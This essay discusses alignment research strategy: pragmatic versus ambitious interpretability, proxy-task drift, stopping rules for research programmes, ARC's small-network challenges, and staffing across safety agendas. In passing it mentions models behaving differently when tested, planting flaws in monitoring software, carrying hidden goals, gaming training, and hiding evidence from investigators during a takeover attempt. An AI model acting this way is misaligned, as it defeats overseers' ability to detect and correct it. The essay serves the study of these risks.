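Richard Ngo objected to the DeepMind post because he fears that pragmatic interpretability may, in practice, mostly produce evidence to influence politicians and the heads of AI companies. He distinguishes this kind of safety work from science, which tries to discover something fundamental about intelligence, and from engineering, which tries to make models more aligned without that kind of discovery. He thinks ambitious interpretability was an attempt at science, while pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering. For example, a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests could become part of a method for correcting them, or it could end up collecting better evidence that they misbehave.

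Ngo also distrusts asking in advance how research will have an impact. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said what their theories would be good for before they had them, and Ngo doubts they would have found them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The computer scientist David Bau took a similar side in an invited response to Nanda at a workshop that December. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compared the state of the field to a transformation in Venetian glassmaking in the seventeenth century.

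Shah replied that most progress is marginal, a view that rests on his belief that the chance of success rises gradually. He added that what Ngo calls engineering includes a lot of what most people would call science, including much academic research. That weakens Ngo's contrast between engineering and science, since a result like the one about Claude Sonnet 4.5 can teach people something about models without being a theory of intelligence. Another commenter, taking a middle position, said that people who look for principled approaches tend to have more ideas than people who look for the easiest adequate fix, and that the current generation of safety researchers may have moved too far towards looking for easy fixes.

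The team's own plans give some support to Ngo's prediction. In his talk, Nanda recommended preparing for when somebody catches a model doing something alarming, such as planting a security flaw in monitoring software. The model might be malicious or merely confused, and he thinks people won't respond properly unless researchers can make a rigorous case for what happened and why it matters. Making that case is persuasion in Ngo's sense. The Sonnet result is close to this too, because it gave Anthropic a better measurement of the model's misbehaviour but didn't make the model behave better.

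But it matters whether researchers will report an innocent explanation when they find one. In the shutdown case they did, although a story about an AI resisting its operators would have swayed politicians more. This kind of persuasion depends on finding out what is true, and the people who decide whether to release a model need it. Ngo himself called pragmatic interpretability more principled than the other work he was criticising. His warning seems most useful as a description of what could happen next if the teams with the most alarming findings also get the most attention.

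### When only the score counts

A critic writing in 2026 thought that the pragmatic approach combined the disadvantages of both alternatives. Interpretability research can succeed by revealing something true about how a model works or by improving a chosen measure of its behaviour, and a project can do either without the other. Researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work, and under the new approach they compete with people who reword a prompt or change the training data. The projects that survive are those that score best on the measure, whether or not they teach anyone anything. Eventually people recognise only improved scores as progress. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers and test results predicts the same thing.

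The critic's example was a recent tool in which one language model describes in words what another model's activations contain. Its developers warn that a description may include things that aren't in the activations, and that they can't tell which part of the activations led to a given description. Such a tool might do well on a safety task for some time before anyone discovered that some of its descriptions were false. The critic advised researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure, and to be honest about which they were doing.

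Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this objection by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Its example is an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to find it. However, the teams had access to a collection of documents that included the ones used to instil the goal. Some teams found the goal through what the DeepMind team calls "a fancy semantic search", which didn't require much understanding of the model.

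*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains what went wrong in cases like this. Success at a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real target. Searching documents works when somebody has used documents to plant a goal, but it may not work on a model that acquired a goal by accident during training, which is the case people are worried about. The same reasoning applies to the DeepMind team's doubt about the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result.

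Both criticisms support choosing better tasks more than doing without tasks. The autoencoder researchers had no useful tasks for six months, and that didn't protect their understanding. But the critic is right that a good score doesn't guarantee a true explanation, and a team that records only scores will find it hard to notice when it has stopped producing true explanations.

### Ten months later

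Ambitious research has continued since the DeepMind team left it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied the sparse models that Gao's group had released and found that a substantial share of their remaining connections can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also builds on that work. Barez and colleagues count the pragmatic and ambitious approaches among six current orientations in the field, which also include studying how a model's abilities develop during training and training models to report on themselves. They think that no single orientation is best for every purpose, and they list how faithfully proxy tasks represent the real problem as an open question.

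Barez and colleagues also see the two camps becoming harder to tell apart. Researchers who redesign a model to make it easier to interpret are making a practical change for an ambitious reason, and Barez and colleagues aren't sure this will ever lead to complete understanding.

The nearest thing to a count comes from *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology. In 2026, 11 of the workshop's 41 papers were about explaining models, up from two the year before, and the growth came from mechanistic methods. Several papers the review highlights use those methods to steer or monitor models, which fits the pragmatic turn. But these are small numbers from one workshop, and they show that interest in the field grew, not that researchers moved from one part of it to another.

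There is no sign yet that the turn to near-term payoffs has deprived ambitious work of resources, but the evidence is too thin to rule it out. Much of the ambitious research published in 2026 probably began before the DeepMind announcement, and papers on sparse models could keep appearing for a while even if few new researchers were taking up the work. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers work on each approach, or asked those who switched what they would otherwise have done. Dilution of effort is also harder to observe than a fall in the number of researchers. The DeepMind team certainly does less reverse-engineering than it once did, but that lowers the chance of a full solution only if the work it dropped was making progress. The team's experience with autoencoders suggests that much of it was not.

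## How can a programme keep its fallbacks without losing its aim?

The DeepMind team might have given up on its autoencoder scores sooner if it had agreed at the start what to try first and what result would make it stop. Rules like these could let a programme keep its fallbacks and still work on its main goal. Nobody has tested them on alignment research, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

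### The monkey and the pedestal

Astro Teller runs X, the laboratory where Google's parent company, Alphabet, tries out very ambitious inventions. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to get a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He thinks the team should spend no time on the pedestal, but he expects a few people to rush off and build one anyway. The boss will eventually ask how things are going, and a good-looking pedestal makes a better answer than a list of reasons why it is hard to teach a monkey to talk.

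Suppose a plan needs two parts, A and C, whose chances of success are independent. A would take four years and has a 90% chance of working, while C would take two years and has a 10% chance. The team gives up as soon as either part fails. If it starts with A, the expected cost is

4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 years

because it has a 90% chance of going on to C. If it starts with C, the expected cost is

2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 years

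The plan has a 9% chance of working in either order, but 58 years of work is enough for about 24 attempts that start with C and only ten that start with A.

Starting with A is expensive because A will probably work, so trying it first rarely saves the team from working on C. In general, it is cheaper to start with C if

t_C(1 − p_A) < t_A(1 − p_C)

where t is the time a part takes and p is its chance of working. With the chances in this example, C would have to take more than 36 years before it made sense to start with A.

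The better order can change if A is useful alone, as a fallback is meant to be. A team that starts with A will end up with A but not C in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Starting with A takes 3.4 years longer on average than starting with C, so it is better if A alone is worth more than 3.4 / 0.81, or about 4.2 years of the team's work. But if A is worth much more than that, a team that starts with C will go on to do A even if C fails. Doing both takes six years, compared with an average of 5.8 for a team that starts with A. Starting with A then saves only about ten weeks, so A's usefulness is a weak reason to do it first, though still a good reason to do it.

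A better reason to start with A is that the project might lose its support. After four years, a team that started with A would probably have something to hand over, while a team that started with C would probably be halfway through A with nothing finished. But what a team learns about C could change what it needs from A. In Wentworth's story, for example, the friend would not have bothered with Monterey if he had known the others were taking the inland road.

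Teller's example from X is Foghorn, a project to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, but making it cheaply enough to compete was hard. X would continue to invest only if the team could show that this was possible within five years, and the team itself decided to end the project. This is one case, told by the head of the laboratory, and it doesn't show how many good projects the rule has ended. The rule doesn't always produce a quick answer, either. DLD's *Radical Innovation*, an interview with Teller, opens with an X team that, after years of work, spent hours presenting the reasons to close its project.

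The Foghorn team also had a target price, and alignment researchers have no equivalent. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth gives advice similar to Teller's. He says the most important thing for most additional researchers is probably to tackle the "Hamming problems", the most important problems in their field, named after the mathematician Richard Hamming. But he also warns against settling too early on a makeshift way of measuring a question. A team that cannot see how to begin on C may have to spend its first months looking for a version of C it can work on.

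Those months can be worth a lot even if the search fails. Suppose that in half of the cases where C fails, the failure would become clear within six months instead of two years. The expected time used by starting with C then falls from 2.4 years to about 1.7.

### 432 numbers that nobody can explain

A team that falls short may have explained a small case completely or a large case partly. Most interpretability research on language models produces partial explanations of large cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, thinks the field has put too little effort into explaining small cases completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a set of test cases that ARC released in January 2026. They are tiny neural networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each does a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest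 number in a list.

ARC asks people to predict a network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, not by running it on many examples and counting the mistakes. A very lazy prediction would be that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. So ARC compares each method with sampling, or running the network on random lists, to see which gives the smaller error for the same amount of computing. A stricter test adds up all the surprise an explanation leaves. The explanation passes if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training the network.

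One network with ten parameters picks the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC analysed the parameters and showed that the mistakes happen only when the two numbers are nearly equal. It also calculated the error rate in a few steps, where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC thinks it more or less understands another network, with 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time.

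The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC discovered that some of its neurons track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number apart from a recent one. Using this idea, ARC built a somewhat bigger network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But ARC still couldn't predict the original network's accuracy as well as sampling could, and said that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

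A result like this is hard to mistake for success. Readers of the post soon offered explanations of parts of the 432-parameter network, including a formula that closely matched the activity of four neurons. ARC encouraged one of these readers but asked for the network's accuracy to be deduced from its parameters instead of from its observed behaviour. There is no such number to ask for when someone explains part of a large language model.

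The challenge seems to have remained unsolved in August 2026. Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*, and wrote in the comments that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". A commenter claimed to have already solved the 432-parameter network, but kept the code private and posted a summary written by an AI model. According to the summary, the predicted accuracy matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Sampling would normally need more than 100 billion runs to be that precise, so it seems more likely that the two figures were not independent.

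A complete result on a small case may not help with larger ones. To explain its ten-parameter network, ARC checked every region of possible inputs one by one. The number of regions can grow exponentially as a network gets deeper, so this method is hopeless for large networks, and ARC wouldn't count it as understanding them. A small complete result is therefore a stage towards a full solution only if the method also works on the next size up. Going from 32 to 432 parameters is a 13.5-fold increase, while Christiano describes the largest models as having trillions of parameters.

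A small network may also lack whatever makes a large one dangerous. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (tsvibt, November 2025) gives the example of a researcher who studies a chess program and decides that it is too simple to reveal much about minds. It advises the researcher to consider whether the same is true of everything else that isn't much like a mind. By that standard, AlgZoo would surely reveal little about minds. ARC replies, in effect, that language models can easily do the same tasks, so nobody will fully understand a language model without being able to explain networks like these. That makes AlgZoo a fair test of ambitious methods, but passing it wouldn't show that a method could find a hidden plan.

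ARC avoids one objection to seeking complete understanding of a network, that no person could hold it all in mind. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Another program reads the explanation and estimates how the network will behave. If ARC succeeded, people would have to trust those estimates without following the reasoning themselves.

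### What would make you stop?

Teller's method also includes agreeing in advance on what would end a project. The podcast Future Around & Find Out summarises the method as starting everything, then using these "kill criteria" to end most projects quickly. If a team waits for results before setting the criteria, it will be deciding whether to end its own jobs.

Stopping rules will end some good projects that look bad early on. Suppose funders back 100 research programmes that each take six years, and ten of them would succeed. A test after two years stops 81 of the 90 bad ones, but also three of the ten good ones. The test cuts the total work from 600 years to 264, and the number of successes from ten to seven. If the funders use the remaining 336 years for more programmes of the same quality, under the same test, they can expect about 16 successes in total.

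That last step requires a supply of equally good programmes. X may have such a supply of inventions, but perhaps only 10 to 20 people have ever developed an original approach to alignment, if the reader of MIRI's strategy update was right. If there is nothing as good to fund next, stopping three of the ten good programmes could be a serious loss. An alignment funder should probably use a looser test than X does, or review a programme that fails the test instead of ending it automatically.

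A programme can also pass every test and still drift from its aim. The simplest sign is that people are spending less of their time on the hard part. Suppose the imaginary interpretability team starts with 60% of its time on the complete account, and that share shrinks by a tenth of its current value each quarter. The first drop is from 60% to 54%, which one busy month could explain, but after two years the share is 26%. The team should compare each quarter with the first one, not just with the quarter before. A fall isn't drift if it happened because the team solved the hard part or openly gave it up.

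Rewritten milestones are another sign that a programme is losing its aim. Suppose the team promised to explain a network ten times larger by the end of the second year. If the annual report then describes the goal as "tools for understanding larger networks", the detector will count as a success. The team can easily guard against this by printing the original milestone next to the result each year. It can change a milestone, but it should say what it learned that made the old one wrong.

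Less obviously, the difficulty can move to a part of the plan that nobody is examining. This is why tsvibt, who has worked on the core problem for about ten years, advises beginners to invent and attack complete proposals for safe AI instead of components. The advice is to break perhaps five, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two of their own and break those too. For the interpretability team, a complete proposal would have to explain who reads the finished account of a network, what they look for and what they do if they find it. The team might discover that its real difficulty lies in answering those questions.

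tsvibt also tells researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping that an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. But tsvibt doesn't ask them to live without fallbacks. Researchers can balance hard problems with work that other people find easier to appreciate, and should keep a line of retreat. Someone who finds the price of working on the core problem too high should say so, which tsvibt thinks is much better than taking a loosely related job and pretending that it addresses the core problem.

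This advice comes from experience, and tsvibt warns that it has no evidence or justification behind it. It is also hard to combine with stopping rules. tsvibt thinks the most important problems tend to be illegible, meaning it is hard to show other people what they are or whether anyone is making progress. A programme working on one of them could fail any test a funder knows how to write. For such a programme, a record of the proposals it has shown to fail, and why each failed, may be the best evidence that somebody is still working on the hard part.

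### A handful of people and several hundred

So far, each programme has had to provide its own fallbacks. Instead, some programmes could produce near-term results while others work only on the hard part. Nobody has a proper count of who does what, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough estimates in full-time equivalents.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff |
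|---|---|
| Improving models' behaviour by adjusting their training | More than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| ARC's mechanistic explanations | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions (Wentworth's subject) | 1–10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they mostly captured work that people can already write papers about, so they may have missed some people working on the hard part. The categories also overlap. The review lists the same names and the same figure of 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability", which may be one estimate listed twice.

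Still, the differences are large. Eight theoretical lines of work with headcount estimates, including the three small ones in the table, total between 14 and 73 people, some counted more than once, while at least 500 work on training. Reverse engineering is the exception among ambitious approaches, and it seems to have had more staff in 2025 than pragmatic interpretability. But some work on detectors and on steering models has the same practical aims as pragmatic interpretability, so the balance is unclear.

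Given these figures, small ambitious programmes have a good reason not to produce substitutes. If two members of a five-person theory group build lie detectors, the group gives up 40% of its work on the hard part, and the field gains two people in an area that already has 10 to 50. In the break-even calculation, the value of a partial result is what it adds to everything else people are producing, which is less if many others are producing the same thing. This reason doesn't apply to by-products and stages, because nobody else is likely to produce them.

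The field also needs a fallback in case its main methods fail. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks many of them would fail together. For example, attempts to influence what models learn may all fail if very capable models try to score well in training no matter how developers set it up. Hiring another hundred people to refine those methods gives little protection against that. He calls ARC's work the most promising single backup plan, so in this case the moonshot is the fallback for the near-term work.

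Christiano also thinks people should begin before the breakdown. He thinks any time gained by near-term methods will probably amount to months or years, and that this period will be chaotic, with everyone busy with immediate threats. AI systems may help, but he doesn't expect them to make preparation unnecessary. This is a reasonable objection to the DeepMind team's policy of waiting for good proxy tasks, at least for the field as a whole, though one team can sensibly wait if another is already working on the problem.

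How many people should work on backup plans depends on how well the main methods are doing. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that no technique now in use has a real chance of working on much more capable systems, and that most alignment work consists of rewarding models for vaguely good behaviour. If so, the field needs far more than a handful of people on alternatives. Christiano is more hopeful. He had said earlier in the discussion that developers could push existing methods much harder, and called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, and a little at fundamentally new methods.

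Dividing the field like this works only if someone notices which problems are being neglected. The *Shallow Review* website sorts research agendas by the problem they address, using a list by David Dalrymple. It lists 24 agendas for specifying human values, but only six for keeping AI systems willing to accept shutdown and correction. A funder could use these counts to look for gaps, though they don't measure the quality of the work or the number of people doing it.

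An ambitious programme with no near-term results also needs a funder who doesn't expect any. Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as paying for work on training but names no funder for agent foundations, though it may have missed some. Terms like those in Ederer and Manso's experiment, with late rewards and a guaranteed payment after an honest failure, would suit this kind of programme. So would X's practice of naming the one question a project has to answer and giving the project a fixed number of years.

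### ARC under its own rules

Christiano has been unusually specific about what ARC expects, so its programme can be compared with these safeguards. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its staff obsolete. Counting smaller benefits too, he expects its work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

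ARC plans to find explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict what it will do in new situations, and then train networks on those predictions. Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that anyone can find them without far more effort than it took to train the network. Finding them is probably the bottleneck, so ARC has recently spent little time on how it would use them, an order of work Teller would approve of.

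ARC also has an intermediate goal that is a step towards its full plan. Its methods might let people estimate how often a model does something very rare and very bad, which sampling can easily miss. ARC says even partial success at this could be useful in practice, and the full plan needs such estimates too.

ARC's stopping rule is incomplete. Christiano says he is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. He also says that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which would be some time in 2027. But he doesn't say which result by then would count as failure. ARC could announce, for instance, that it will reconsider the whole approach if no method has matched sampling on the 432-parameter network by August 2027.

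Meanwhile, ARC has put part of its effort into an easier problem. Its White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, uses untrained networks with random parameters. Contestants have to estimate a network's average output with limited computing. ARC hopes to develop methods for random networks first and then adapt them to each step of training. Its own methods already beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the networks get deeper.

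ARC's work on random networks could be a sensible stage or the beginning of drift. Random networks have learned nothing, so a method might do very well on them without helping to explain anything a trained model has learned. ARC is excited that it can now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined score, and the DeepMind team once felt much the same about autoencoders. ARC at least knows what its score means, and has said openly why it is working on the easier problem. But if it runs several more rounds on random networks and nobody tries a winning method on a network that has had a little training, the work will look much more like drift.

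Even a clear score doesn't prevent mistakes about progress. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one contestant's report on the first phase, describes a team that spent most of its effort on calculating the answer from the parameters. The team believed this was beating sampling, but it had misread a comparison table. An improved form of sampling turned out to be better, with less than half the error of the contest's standard sampling method for the same amount of computing. The team found its mistake because it had something simple to compare its favourite method with. One entry doesn't refute ARC's bet, but ARC lets contestants use any method, so it could learn from the contest that its own approach is losing. In later rounds it will give one prize for the best score and another for its favourite idea in a technical report, which should give contestants some reason to explain what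 they did.

ARC has described some of the work that would remain if it succeeded. A commenter objected that a model's parameters can't show whether its behaviour is what people wanted, because that depends on the people and the situation. Christiano may have given part of an answer when another reader asked how ARC's methods would reveal that a chess program wasn't trying to win. He said that people could also ask how likely an incident would be to look terrible if they investigated it, and that this estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. The estimate wouldn't rise if the model could ensure that investigators found nothing. He thinks that answering such questions would solve most of the problem, but calls it "far from bulletproof".

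Guaranteed-safe AI is harder to judge. In this family of approaches, an AI system's output comes with a quantified guarantee that it meets a formal specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Safeguarded AI, the programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is one of them. Arb Research describes two possible uses. People could get work they can trust from systems they don't fully trust, or a gatekeeper could stand between a dangerous system and its users and let through only actions it can prove are safe.

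Arb Research notes that this approach doesn't require people to find out what an AI system secretly knows, but does require them to solve "ontology", which means finding a way to describe the world, and the harms they want to avoid, in terms that a proof can use. That looks like the hard part. Two of the five outputs that the review lists for 2025 are about software that comes with a proof of correctness. Software is a much easier case, because a programmer can often write down exactly what a program should do. Verified software would be valuable even if nothing else worked, and the tools for producing it might also help with proofs about the physical world. Whether this work is a step towards the full goal or a substitute for it depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the proofs and how much in describing the world.

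Someone could test whether work on verified software advances the main goal by trying to guarantee the behaviour of one physical system, such as a warehouse robot that works near people. If writing a usable description of the warehouse took a month and the proof took two years, better proof tools would be a step towards the main goal. If nobody could agree on what the description should contain, that would be the hard problem to work on first, and more verified software would not bring the programme much closer to its goal. Arb Research estimates that between 10 and 100 people work on guaranteed-safe AI, which is far too vague to show how many are working on the description.
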